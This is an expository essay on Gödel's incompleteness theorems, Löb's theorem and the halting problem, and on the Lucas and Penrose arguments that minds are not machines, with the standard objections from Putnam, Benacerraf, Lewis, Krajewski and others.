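# Gödel's theorems as arguments about the safety of artificial agents, and the standard objections

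## What Gödel's theorems say and what they require

In 1931, Kurt Gödel published two incompleteness theorems about the limits of formal proof. The first is that any consistent system of axioms that covers elementary arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements neither proved nor refuted. The second is that no such system proves its own consistency. Both theorems are about what follows from given axioms by given rules. People have used them to draw conclusions about minds and machines, though neither theorem is about those subjects.

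Since 1961 philosophers have used the theorems to argue against mechanism, the thesis that a computer program could reproduce the human mind or its mathematical ability. They argue that a computer doing mathematics follows fixed rules, so there is some truth that it cannot prove but a human mathematician can see. Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel’s theorems*, counts this argument among the best-known philosophical applications of the two results.

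Since the 2000s, other writers have applied the theorems to the safety of artificial intelligence. They suggest that if mathematics contains truths that no system can prove, perhaps nobody can ever guarantee that an artificial agent is safe, or "friendly". That word comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) used "Friendly AI" for systems that make real-world plans and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. It also described an ideal, before any design trade-offs, in which the designers definitely know that their software is perfectly reliable. Researchers have since replaced the term with "AI alignment", a change that the Alignment Forum's *friendly artificial intelligence* page dates to around 2015.

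Appeals to Gödel have a poor record in general. The logician Torkel Franzén collected examples from internet newsgroups, including ones devoted to politics, religion and hip-hop. In *Gödel on the net*, he judges that most of them range from nonsensical to merely technically inaccurate. The mistake is usually to leave out one of the theorems' conditions, so these need to be stated carefully.

### Formal systems, and four things to ask of them

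A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a computer can check. A proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by one of the rules, and the last statement is the theorem. A typical rule is modus ponens, which allows one to infer B from A and "if A then B". As *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users* explains, one can check such a step by the form of the statements, without knowing what they mean.

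The standard example is Peano arithmetic. Its language has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the usual logical vocabulary. Seven basic axioms govern these symbols and alone form a weak system called Robinson arithmetic. Peano arithmetic adds induction: if zero has a property, and the number after any number with that property also has it, then every number has it. There is one induction axiom for each property that the language can express, so there are infinitely many axioms, but a program can still check whether a given sentence is one of them.

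A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if it proves only true statements. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. If it proves neither, the statement is independent of the system.

Soundness implies consistency, but a consistent system can be unsound. An example is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the new axiom is false, but adding it creates no contradiction because, by the second theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In the blog post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses such systems to show why a proof of incompleteness that assumes soundness is weaker than one that assumes only consistency.

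### The first theorem

Suppose a formal system F is consistent, a computer can recognise its axioms, and it contains or interprets Robinson arithmetic. Then some sentence in the language of F can be neither proved nor disproved in F.

All of these conditions are needed. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it is trivially complete. Taking all the true sentences of arithmetic as axioms would give a consistent and complete system, but no program could recognise the axioms, so nobody could check a proof. The theorems also don't apply to some useful theories that contain too little arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* lists several that are complete: arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, and the elementary theory of the real numbers and Euclidean geometry, which Alfred Tarski proved complete. For each of these, an algorithm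 can settle every question in the language. Popular accounts tend to omit these exceptions. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, writes that no formal system of mathematics can ever be complete, but Tarski's geometry is a counterexample.

When F meets the conditions, adding the independent sentence as a new axiom does not make the system complete, because the enlarged system meets the same conditions and has an independent sentence of its own.

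### Building the Gödel sentence

Gödel's proof constructs a particular independent sentence, which a program could write out from a description of F. The proof first assigns a number to each symbol, each string of symbols and each list of strings, so that every sentence and every proof has its own code number, much as any text file is already a long binary number. Facts about sentences can then be expressed as facts about numbers. For example, "this list is a proof of that sentence" becomes an arithmetical relation between two code numbers. Because checking a proof is mechanical, F can prove every true instance of this relation and refute every false one.

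This relation lets us define the provability predicate, Prov. Prov(A) is the arithmetical sentence "some number is the code of a proof in F of A". (Strictly, the code number of A goes inside the brackets, not A itself.) If F proves A, then F also proves Prov(A), because the proof of A has a code number, and F can prove that this number codes a proof of A.

Self-reference needs a trick. Some formulas have a blank in them, as "x is even" does. Consider the operation that takes the code number of such a formula and puts that very number into the blank. This is a mechanical operation on numbers, so the language of F can describe it. Now take the formula "F does not prove the sentence that results from performing this operation on x", and let b be its code number. Put b into the blank. The resulting sentence, G, denies that F proves the sentence one gets by performing the operation on b, and that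 sentence is G. So F proves the equivalence

G ↔ not Prov(G).

G is the Gödel sentence of F. People often paraphrase it as "I am not provable", but the Stanford Encyclopedia entry advises caution about this reading, because the construction guarantees only that G and the formal statement that G is unprovable in F have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning.

Suppose F proved G. Then F would prove Prov(G), as it does for anything it proves. But by the equivalence it would also prove "not Prov(G)", which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G.

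Consistency alone does not rule out F refuting G. If F proved "not G", it would prove that some number codes a proof of G. Yet for each number 0, 1, 2 and so on, F would also prove that this number does not. F would then be defective but not necessarily inconsistent, because no finite proof in F can combine these infinitely many results into a contradiction. Gödel ruled this case out by assuming a slightly stronger property than consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a modified sentence, roughly "for every proof of this sentence there is a shorter disproof". If F is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute that sentence.

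If F is consistent, no number codes a proof of G. G is equivalent to that claim, so G is true. If F is inconsistent, it proves everything, including G, and G is false. The phrase "true but unprovable" therefore assumes that F is consistent. Gödel's argument establishes the conditional "if F is consistent, then G is true" without that assumption, but anyone who asserts G itself needs a reason to think that F is consistent.

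### The second theorem and Löb's theorem

The reasoning behind that conditional uses only elementary facts about proofs and code numbers, and it can be formalized in F if F has slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem requires. F then proves "if Con(F), then G", where Con(F) is the arithmetical sentence "no number codes a proof in F of 0 = 1". If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do. So a consistent F does not prove Con(F), which is the second incompleteness theorem. Peano arithmetic is strong enough for the theorem to apply.

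The result depends on how one writes the consistency statement. With Rosser's artificial notion of proof in place of the ordinary one, F does prove its own "consistency". The theorem holds for provability predicates that satisfy three conditions:

1. If F proves A, then F proves Prov(A).
2. F proves that if Prov(A → B) and Prov(A), then Prov(B).
3. F proves that if Prov(A), then Prov(Prov(A)).

The theorem rules out proving within F that F is consistent, but it doesn't rule out knowing this in some other way. A proof within F would be no evidence anyway. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's logic textbook, points out that an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent. The theorem's more serious effect was to undermine David Hilbert's hope of using a weak, uncontroversial system to prove that the powerful ones are consistent.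 If set theory cannot prove its own consistency, then no weaker system whose theorems set theory also proves can prove set theory consistent.

Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 states that if F proves "Prov(A) → A", then F already proves A. The formula "Prov(A) → A" says that if A is provable in F, then A is true. So if F does not prove a statement, it also does not prove that a proof of that statement would be reliable. This limit matters for agents that act only on proofs.

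The proof uses the three conditions and the same self-reference trick. Assume that F proves Prov(A) → A.

1. Construct a sentence S such that F proves S ↔ (Prov(S) → A).
2. By the first two conditions, F proves that if Prov(S), then Prov(Prov(S)) → Prov(A).
3. By the third condition, F proves Prov(S) → Prov(Prov(S)). Combining this with step 2, F proves Prov(S) → Prov(A).
4. By the assumption, F therefore proves Prov(S) → A.
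5. By step 1 that conditional is equivalent to S, so F proves S, and hence also Prov(S).
6. From steps 4 and 5, F proves A.

The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose F proves Con(F), that is, "not Prov(0 = 1)". A false antecedent makes any conditional true, so F also proves "Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, F proves 0 = 1. So a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

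### Halting, Rice's theorem and a second road to incompleteness

Arguments about AI safety rely at least as often on a related result about programs. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program stops or runs forever. No program solves it in every case. If one did, we could use it as a subroutine in a new program q. Given the text of any program p, q uses the subroutine to check whether p halts when its input is its own text. If p halts, q loops forever; otherwise, q stops. When run on its own text, q would therefore halt if and only if it did not halt, so the subroutine cannot exist.

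Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found that the word "halt" does not occur in that paper. Turing proved that related problems are undecidable, among them whether a program ever prints a given symbol. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think Turing deserves qualified credit, since the printing problem and the halting problem translate easily into each other.

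Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to behaviour in general. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Behaviour means the outputs a program gives for its inputs, not how it is written or how long it takes to run. An algorithm can easily decide whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines or stops within a thousand steps, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever outputs the word "launch". Given any program p and input x, one can write a new program that silently runs p on x and, if that run ends, outputs "launch". The new program outputs the word exactly when p halts on x, so an algorithm that could always tell whether a program outputs "launch" would solve the halting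 problem. The general proof follows the same pattern.

The undecidability of the halting problem also implies incompleteness, without the need for a Gödel sentence. Suppose a formal system F were sound, complete and able to state facts about programs. We could then find out whether any program halts by listing the proofs in F until one shows either that the program halts or that it runs forever. The search would end because F is complete, and the answer would be right because F is sound. That would solve the halting problem, so no such F exists. When a program does halt, a record of its finite run serves as a proof, so a sound F must fail to prove that some programs run forever when they do. Valmari (2014), in *A Simple Character String Proof of the “True but Unprovable” Version*, proves incompleteness in the same truth-based form: every such theory of the natural numbers either proves a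 false sentence or fails to prove a true one.

This argument assumes soundness. Aaronson's post assumes only consistency, and replaces the halting problem with an easier task. Given a program that may accept, reject or run forever, the solver must always answer "accepts" or "rejects", and must be correct if the program does either. If the program runs forever, either answer is allowed. Much the same self-defeating construction shows that no program can do this task. But if a system that can reason about programs were both complete and consistent, a program could do the task by searching that system for a proof or disproof of "this program accepts". So no such system is both complete and consistent.

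"Undecidable" has two meanings in this literature that are easy to confuse. A single sentence is undecidable in a given system if the system neither proves nor refutes it, and this report calls such a sentence "independent". A problem, meaning an infinite family of questions, is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. A single yes-or-no question is never undecidable in this second sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

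### Unprovable in what?

Independence is always relative to a named system, and ordinary number theory gives the clearest illustration. Take a whole number and write it as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in powers of 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1 again, and carry on. Starting from 3, the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it runs 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps climbing for a very long time. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. He assigned each term an ordinal, a kind of number that set theory uses to extend counting past the finite. The ordinals shrink at every step, and a shrinking sequence of ordinals must end.

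In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. Mathematicians had already had a proof of the theorem for nearly forty years, so nobody concluded that it was doubtful or beyond human knowledge. Earlier, in 1936, Gerhard Gentzen had used an induction principle for ordinals to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and by the second incompleteness theorem Peano arithmetic cannot prove that principle. *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic* (2021) credits Gentzen with the first mathematically natural example of incompleteness, and treats Goodstein's theorem as a restatement of it in terms of whole numbers.

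Some independent statements are harder to settle than others. Standard set theory neither proves nor refutes the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets, and there is no agreed stronger system that settles it. But set theory does prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so proves Peano arithmetic's Gödel sentence, although it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence if it is consistent.

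## Lucas's argument that no machine equals a mind

People were already using Gödel's theorem to argue that machines cannot think when Turing (1950) replied to them in the journal *Mind*. He called their argument the "mathematical objection" and restated it with his own 1936 result, which applies to machines directly. One can describe another machine to a digital computer that has unlimited memory and answers yes-or-no questions, and ask whether that machine will ever answer "Yes" to anything. For any such computer, one can construct a description about which it will answer wrongly or never answer. The objectors claimed that the human intellect has no such limitation.

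Turing replied that they had stated this last claim without proof. He granted that catching a machine in an error gives people a genuine feeling of superiority, but he didn't attach much importance to it. People often give wrong answers themselves, and the person has beaten only that one machine, since a cleverer one might answer the same question correctly. *A Theorem about Computationalism and "Absolute" Truth* (Charlesworth, 2016) quotes a related point Turing made in 1947, that the theorems come close to showing that an infallible machine cannot be intelligent but put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that makes mistakes.

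The logician Emil Post had reasoned the same way even earlier. According to Krajewski's *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (2020), Post wrote in 1941 that no machine would ever give a complete logic, because once we had built the machine we could prove a theorem that it does not prove. On reflection, he decided that this doesn't show that man is not a machine, only that man cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking he can.

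### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel gave his own view on 26 December 1951, in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society first published in 1995. He imagined someone who writes down a list of axioms and rules, claims to perceive with mathematical certainty that they are all correct, and also claims that they contain all of mathematics. Gödel argued that this person contradicts himself. If he perceives that the axioms are correct, he also perceives that they are consistent. But by the second incompleteness theorem the axioms do not prove their own consistency, so he has a mathematical insight that they do not contain.

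Gödel concluded from this that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or some arithmetical problems are absolutely unsolvable for the mind, or both.

To see why, suppose that the first alternative is false and that some machine generates exactly the theorems humans could ever prove. Gödel assumed that human mathematics is consistent and essentially correct. The machine's formal system is then consistent, and the arithmetical sentence expressing its consistency is true. The machine does not generate that sentence, so no human could ever prove it. Nor could anyone refute it, since it is true. Unlike Goodstein's theorem, which can be proved in a stronger system, this sentence could never be settled by any human proof.

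Gödel believed the first alternative, that the mind is not a machine, and he shared Hilbert's confidence that there are no mathematical problems people can never solve. But he claimed only the disjunction. Solomon Feferman, who edited Gödel's collected works, thought this was because Gödel did not believe he had a conclusive proof that mechanism is false (quoted in Charlesworth). Gödel's argument refutes anyone who claims to *know* that certain axioms are correct and contain all of human mathematics. It doesn't rule out that such axioms exist without anyone knowing it. In 1972 Gödel told the logician Hao Wang that a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it empirically. But they could not prove, he said, that it was equivalent or that it produced only correct theorems.

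### Lucas's argument as a contest

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas claimed the conclusion that Gödel had held back from. He read his paper to the Oxford Philosophical Society on 30 October 1959, and it came out as Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*. He later explained, in Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, that he wrote it in the wake of Turing's 1950 paper and wanted to show that minds are not Turing machines. One can set out the argument as follows:

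1. A machine has a finite stock of operations and starting assumptions, so it corresponds to a formal system S. The statements that the machine can produce as true correspond to the theorems of S.
2. A machine that equals a mind must be able to do elementary arithmetic, and it must be consistent, because minds have both properties.
3. By the first incompleteness theorem, S has a Gödel sentence G, and the machine cannot produce G as true.
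4. A mind that follows Gödel's proof can see that G is true.
5. The mind can therefore do something that this machine cannot, so the mind is not this machine.
6. The same reasoning applies to any machine that anyone could name, so no machine equals a mind.

Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist, who holds that the mind is a machine, moves first. The mechanist names a definite machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas replies with its Gödel sentence. The mechanist may then improve the machine, for example by adding that sentence to its axioms. But the improved machine corresponds to a different system with its own Gödel sentence, and Lucas replies with that. The mechanist may even build in an operation that adds Gödel sentences endlessly. That operation is also a definite rule, so the machine that includes it still has a Gödel sentence it cannot produce.

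The game was also Lucas's answer to Turing, who had said that nobody could triumph over all machines at once. Lucas said that he didn't need to, because he was asking whether a mind and a machine could be the same, not whether minds are superior. He admitted that the questions on which machines fail are rather trivial. But a mechanist needs one machine that does everything a mind does, so it is enough to find one fault in each machine that the mechanist names.

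Lucas's inference is valid. If every machine missed some truth that Lucas could see, he would not be a machine, even if the truth differed from one machine to another. But "every machine" includes any machine whose arithmetical output is exactly what Lucas could produce. He has to show that he can see a truth that such a machine would miss, and he cannot assume that no such machine exists.

Most mathematical logicians reject the argument, according to Krajewski, but they don't all object to the same step. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and later gave versions of his own.

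### From a machine to a formal system

Premise 1 looks the safest, and Krajewski thinks it is the least controversial. Parallel processing, neural networks and machine learning make more calculations practical, but they don't enlarge the class of functions a machine can compute in principle. Lucas allowed that a sufficiently complex machine might acquire a mind, but he said it would then no longer be a machine. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "machine" means. Krajewski avoids this by defining a machine as anything whose operation reduces to the kind of steps Turing described.

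The philosopher Paul Benacerraf and others objected that the phrase "produce as true" mixes a mechanical act, producing, with a human one, recognising truth. Krajewski suggests imagining a machine that prints sentences and marks some of them with a green light. We can then ask whether any machine marks exactly those arithmetical sentences that people can come to accept, and we don't have to decide whether the machine understands truth.

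A less obvious difficulty arises in turning the printed sentences into a formal system. Charlesworth notes that logicians usually do this by adding everything that follows logically from what the machine prints. Suppose a machine prints "91 is prime" one day and "91 is not prime" a year later, and draws no further conclusions from either. People make this kind of mistake too. But the corresponding formal system is inconsistent, so it proves every sentence in its language, although the machine printed only one falsehood.

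Machines that can retract statements raise another problem for Lucas's argument. Lucas discussed a proposal by the logician Hartley Rogers, in which a machine adopts unproved conjectures as provisional axioms and drops any that lead to a contradiction. He replied that such a machine either proceeds at random, which makes it a poor imitation of intelligence, or follows rules, in which case Gödel's method applies to it. But Gödel's theorem also requires that a program could list the statements the machine keeps. If the machine can withdraw a statement at any time, no finite part of its run shows that it will keep that statement, and there may be no program that lists the statements it keeps for good. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this point in 1995. Mathematicians sometimes withdraw a proof they had accepted, he wrote, and a program that imitated them in this respect would have to be of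 a kind that Gödel's theorem does not cover.

Other critics, surveyed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, objected to how much the argument idealises people. David Boyer pointed out that a person produces only finitely many statements in a lifetime, so a machine could store them all. Lucas answered that he was concerned with what a living person could go on to do. Daniel Dennett objected that people do not just utter theorems; they also joke, make slips of the tongue and contradict themselves. Lucas replied that he was giving mechanists the benefit of the doubt by assuming that they could explain this behaviour. These replies seem fair, because mechanism is a claim about what is possible in principle. But if we ignore a person's death and limited memory, we should also ignore the machine's hardware limits.

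### Knowing that the machine is consistent

Putnam made the best-known objection to Lucas, which is aimed at premise 4. Gödel's proof shows only that *if S is consistent*, then G is true. Speaks (2018) notes in *Incompleteness and the possibility of AI* that this conditional is itself provable in S, so the machine can produce it too. To do better than the machine, Lucas has to assert G without the "if", which requires knowing that S is consistent.

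*The Gödelian Argument* (Lucas 2003), the text of a 1996 talk, gives two replies. One is that we can sometimes prove a system consistent using principles from outside it, as Gentzen did for Peano arithmetic. But a machine that has Gentzen's induction principle among its axioms can carry out the same proof. Lucas also admits that such proofs depend on the wider principles being consistent. If S can prove everything that a person could ever prove, the person has no wider principles to appeal to.

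Lucas's original paper relied heavily on the idea that we see the truth of G by "standing outside the system". Krajewski doubts that standing outside gives us any special insight. His example is New Foundations, the philosopher W. V. Quine's system of set theory. Logicians studied it from outside, but when Krajewski wrote, they did not know whether it was consistent, so they could not tell whether its Gödel sentence was true. Martin Davis, whom Charlesworth quotes, lists five eminent logicians, including Quine, who seriously proposed systems that turned out to be inconsistent.

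The other reply requires the mechanist to vouch for the machine's consistency. Lucas imagines two examinations. In the first, he asks whether the machine is consistent. If the mechanist can't vouch for that, the machine fails, because an inconsistent machine would prove every statement and so could not represent a mind. If the mechanist does vouch for it, the machine fails the second examination, because Lucas now knows that it is consistent, so he can assert its Gödel sentence, G. In a shorter version, Lucas asks the mechanist whether the machine can prove G. If it can, it is inconsistent. If it can't, there is a statement it can't prove, so it is consistent and G is true.

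But the mechanist may not know the answer to either question. No algorithm decides, for every machine, whether it is consistent. Krajewski argues that requiring the mechanist to name only consistent machines presupposes that a human being has an ability no machine has, which is what Lucas set out to prove. Lucas answered that he needs a guarantee of consistency only for machines that someone seriously proposes as models of a mind. For a machine that proves the theorems of Peano arithmetic, this guarantee is available and Lucas wins the round, but nobody thinks that a mind is such a machine. For a machine as capable as Lucas, it is unclear who could give the guarantee.

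Even a trustworthy guarantee that S is consistent would not separate Lucas from the machine, because both could use it to derive G. The machine would do so by taking the consistency of S as an additional axiom. Lucas would say that the new axiom makes it a different machine, but by that standard, Lucas also becomes different when he hears the mechanist's assurance.

### A machine that nobody could identify

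Benacerraf's 1967 objection applies even if human minds are consistent. A person must know a machine's program to write down its Gödel sentence, and must understand the program well to trust that sentence. A program equivalent to a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand, in which case we could be machines without being able to find out which ones.

Lucas replied that he would not have to work alone. When Lucas first presented the paper, the philosopher Michael Dummett pointed out that all the mathematicians in the world could help him, and Lucas later added that computers could help too, by translating the program into a more readable language. He also put the burden of proof on the mechanist. If Lucas is a machine, he argued, he must be a particular machine, and it must be possible in principle to know which.

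If Lucas were a machine, he would have to be a particular machine, but it does not follow that anyone could recognise it. Krajewski points out that someone can have the complete text of a program and still have no idea what it does, as often happens with large programs. So even if Lucas's helpers had the right program, they might not be able to tell whether its output was consistent.

Lucas's description of the game hides this gap. He says that mechanism is unproven if the mechanist fails to produce a model without faults, and that it is refuted because the mechanist *necessarily* fails. But mechanism is the claim that a suitable machine exists, which could be true even if it is impossible for people to exhibit the machine and show that it is suitable.

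Krajewski illustrates this possibility with a robot he calls Luke. In his example, people start a civilisation of robots, which evolve through mutation and selection for many generations until one is born whose mathematical abilities exactly match those of Lucas. Nobody wrote Luke's program, and nobody can understand it. Lucas can say that if Luke is consistent, then Luke's Gödel sentence is true, and Luke can say the same about Lucas. Neither can show that the other is consistent or discover that they are equivalent.

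Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, turned Lucas's method on Lucas himself. He did not believe that what looked to him like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle the matter, though he was not defending mechanism. His example, now called the Whiteley sentence, is "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, there is a truth that he cannot consistently assert. Anyone else can assert it, yet nobody infers from this that other people have a different kind of mind from Lucas.

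The comparison with a Gödel sentence is loose, because "consistently assert" has no exact definition, while a Gödel sentence is a statement about whole numbers. Philosophers have disagreed about how much the parallel shows. Still, it makes clear that when an outsider can assert a sentence that a system cannot, the reason may be only that the sentence is about the system and not the outsider. If Lucas were a machine, the machine's Gödel sentence would be about him, so he would no longer be the outsider.

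### Whether people are consistent

Premise 2 also has critics, who think that human reasoning may be inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its Gödel sentence. Lucas's method relies on a sentence that the machine cannot prove, so it does not apply to people if they are inconsistent machines.

Lucas had expected this objection. He agreed that people contradict themselves, but called their inconsistencies "mistakes rather than set policies". When people notice a contradiction, they try to correct it. An inconsistent machine would output both contradictory statements without correcting either, and it would output every other statement as well. Since people don't believe everything, Lucas concluded that they are not inconsistent machines.

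This assumes that a machine with a contradiction somewhere in its principles would soon draw every possible conclusion from it, but a machine need not work that way. The contradiction might lie so deep that the machine never reaches it. The machine might also use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. Or it might correct its errors as it finds them, just as Lucas says people do. Mathematicians have sometimes failed to notice errors for years. They widely accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem until Percy Heawood found a flaw in 1890. Gottlob Frege did not see that his own system of logic contained a contradiction. Even after mathematicians discovered the paradoxes of set theory, they went on working normally in most fields.

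None of this shows that people are inconsistent in a way they could never correct. Krajewski himself finds that very implausible. Lucas also made the Kantian suggestion that we have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this assumption might be necessary and still false. Premise 4 needs more than an assumption, because Lucas claims to *see* that G is true.

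Some critics say that we may be consistent machines that do not know their own consistency, while others say that we may be inconsistent machines. Krajewski argues that the critics need not choose between these objections, because Lucas's argument fails whether or not we are consistent. Gödel's theorems leave three possibilities open: the mind is not a machine, it is an inconsistent machine, or it is a consistent machine that cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. They exclude only a mind that is a consistent machine and also proves the sentence expressing that machine's consistency.

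### Answering every machine

Because a program can write out Gödel sentences, several critics concluded that a machine could play Lucas's side of the game as well as he does. Lucas disagreed because of what happens when the game goes on for a long time.

The mechanist can add the first Gödel sentence to the machine, then the second, and so on. After infinitely many additions, the mechanist can put all of them into one machine, and Lucas can start again with that machine's Gödel sentence. Counting these stages requires ordinals. To carry on, a player needs a notation for each new ordinal, but no algorithm supplies notations for all the ordinals the game could reach. Lucas took this as a point in his favour, arguing that when the existing notations run out, people invent new ones by ingenuity and not by following a rule. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter drew the opposite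 conclusion, that because no rule covers every case, any human being will at some point be unable to carry on. Lucas says he is confident that people can always continue, but he gives no proof.

David Lewis made a closely related objection in 1969. He described a "Lucas arithmetic", which contains all the truths that Lucas's method would yield if carried through completely. Lewis accepted that no machine could have exactly this output, and that anyone who could produce all of it would not be a machine. But he saw no reason to think that Lucas could tell, in general, which sentences belong to it. Lucas replied that he needs only the one sentence that defeats the machine he is considering. That works against a particular machine whose consistency he has established. But Premise 6 covers every machine, so he must be able to find the right sentence in every case, which is the ability Lewis questioned.

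Krajewski turns these worries into a theorem that applies to any systematic way of playing Lucas's side, whether or not it uses Gödel sentences. It builds on work by Wang in 1974 and G. Lee Bowie in 1982. Number all the machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Let F be the player's procedure, which takes the number n of a machine and returns an arithmetical sentence F(n) as the reply. Krajewski assumes three things:

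1. A computer can carry out F, although for some machines the calculation may never end.
2. F gives a reply to every consistent machine, since any of them might be the one that equals a mind.
3. If Mₙ is consistent, then F(n) is not among the sentences that Mₙ produces.

These requirements are weak, and the replies don't have to be true. Krajewski nevertheless proves that the set of all F's replies is inconsistent.

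Suppose the set of replies is consistent. By the first assumption, a computer can list its members, so some machine Mₖ produces exactly these sentences. Mₖ is then consistent, so by the second assumption F assigns it a reply, the sentence F(k). By the third assumption, Mₖ does not produce F(k). But F(k) is one of the replies, and Mₖ produces all of them. This is a contradiction, so the set of replies is inconsistent.

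If Lucas replies to each machine with its Gödel sentence, a single mistake is enough to commit him to a claim that elementary arithmetic refutes. Suppose he asserts the Gödel sentence of an inconsistent machine. That sentence is true only if the machine's system does not prove it, and an inconsistent system proves every sentence. The Gödel sentence is therefore false, and one can show this by writing out its proof and checking it with elementary arithmetic.

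A cautious player could avoid this by replying only to machines he can prove consistent. If his proofs are sound, he will never contradict himself. But if his procedure is mechanical, the theorem implies that there are consistent machines he never replies to, and he cannot rule out that he is one of them.

A defender of Lucas will reject the first assumption, that a computer can carry out the procedure. Lucas does reject it when he appeals to ingenuity. Krajewski's theorem does not apply to a player who can do what no computer can. But saying that Lucas is such a player assumes that his mind is not a machine, which is the conclusion of the argument. Krajewski claims that this method cannot refute mechanism without assuming that it is false, but he does not claim that mechanism is true.

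### A disjunction for fallible agents

Gödel's more cautious conclusion survives these objections better than Lucas's, but it still depends on the assumption that human mathematics is consistent. Charlesworth tries to reach a similar disjunction without that assumption. He defines an agent as any function whose inputs are numbers that encode questions and whose outputs are numbers that encode answers. Such an agent may contradict itself, leave questions unanswered and get more than 99% of its answers wrong.

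Charlesworth's questions are about whether programs halt. Each question gives the agent two statements, "program P halts" and "program P does not halt", and asks it to choose the true one. He proves that at least one of the following holds for every agent:

- No software can exactly simulate the agent's inputs and outputs.
- There is a particular question of this kind for which the agent fails to choose the true statement.

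If both alternatives were false, some software would simulate the agent, and the agent would always choose the true statement. That software would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Charlesworth also shows that any program that simulates the agent can be used to compute a specific question on which the agent fails.

The agent has to choose between two opposite statements. If we instead gave it one statement at a time and asked whether the statement was true, an agent that always says "true" would be a counterexample to the theorem. Such an agent is easy to simulate and never fails to recognise a truth.

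Charlesworth avoids assuming infallibility, but his second alternative is weaker than Gödel's as a result. No proof that a human mind could conceive would solve Gödel's absolutely unsolvable problems. Charlesworth's agent fails on a question if it gives the wrong answer or no answer, but a different agent might find the same question easy. The same agent might even answer correctly if its program had a different code number.

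Charlesworth observes that one's probabilities for the two alternatives should add up to at least 1. The second is hard to doubt for human beings, since people make mistakes about programs and give up on difficult ones. Someone almost certain of it can consistently give the first any probability, so the theorem gives hardly any reason to doubt mechanism. The theorem is also close to the result Turing described in 1950, that every machine answers some question wrongly or not at all. Turing replied that people often give wrong answers too.

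## Penrose's argument and the knowledge of one's own soundness

Lucas could not explain how he would know that a machine as capable as himself was consistent. Penrose tried to explain this in two ways. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and much of *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argues that mathematicians would recognise the soundness of any method they actually used. In a second argument, near the end of the third chapter of *Shadows*, he supposes that he is the machine and infers its soundness from his own, so nobody has to inspect it.

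Penrose holds that no program could reproduce even the outward behaviour of a conscious brain, and he suggests that consciousness depends on a quantum-gravity process in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. In his reply to nine commentaries on *Shadows*, Penrose (1996) recalls that he was close to believing that a programmed computer could have a mind until he attended logic lectures at Cambridge in 1952–53, where he learned that Gödel had shown how to go beyond any system of rules, so long as one can trust the rules. According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), a sympathetic account, Gödelian arguments still suggest to him that no algorithm can produce human consciousness.

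### An algorithm that mathematicians know to be sound

Penrose's version of the incompleteness theorem is about programs that take a whole number as input. All such programs are numbered, and C(q, n) is the run of program q on input n. The method A takes q and n and tries to show that C(q, n) never ends. It is sound if it halts only when C(q, n) runs forever. A sound method may still fail to halt for some runs that never end.

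1. Give A the same number twice. The run A(n, n) depends on only one number, so some program in the list carries it out. If that program has number k, then A(n, n) is the same computation as C(k, n) for every n.
2. In particular, A(k, k) is the same computation as C(k, k).
3. If A(k, k) halted, C(k, k) would run forever, because A is sound. But a computation cannot both halt and run forever.
4. So C(k, k) runs forever, and A never halts to confirm it.

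Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow these steps and learn that C(k, k) runs forever. A cannot establish this, so A is not the whole of that person's method. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not find truth by using an algorithm they could know to be sound.

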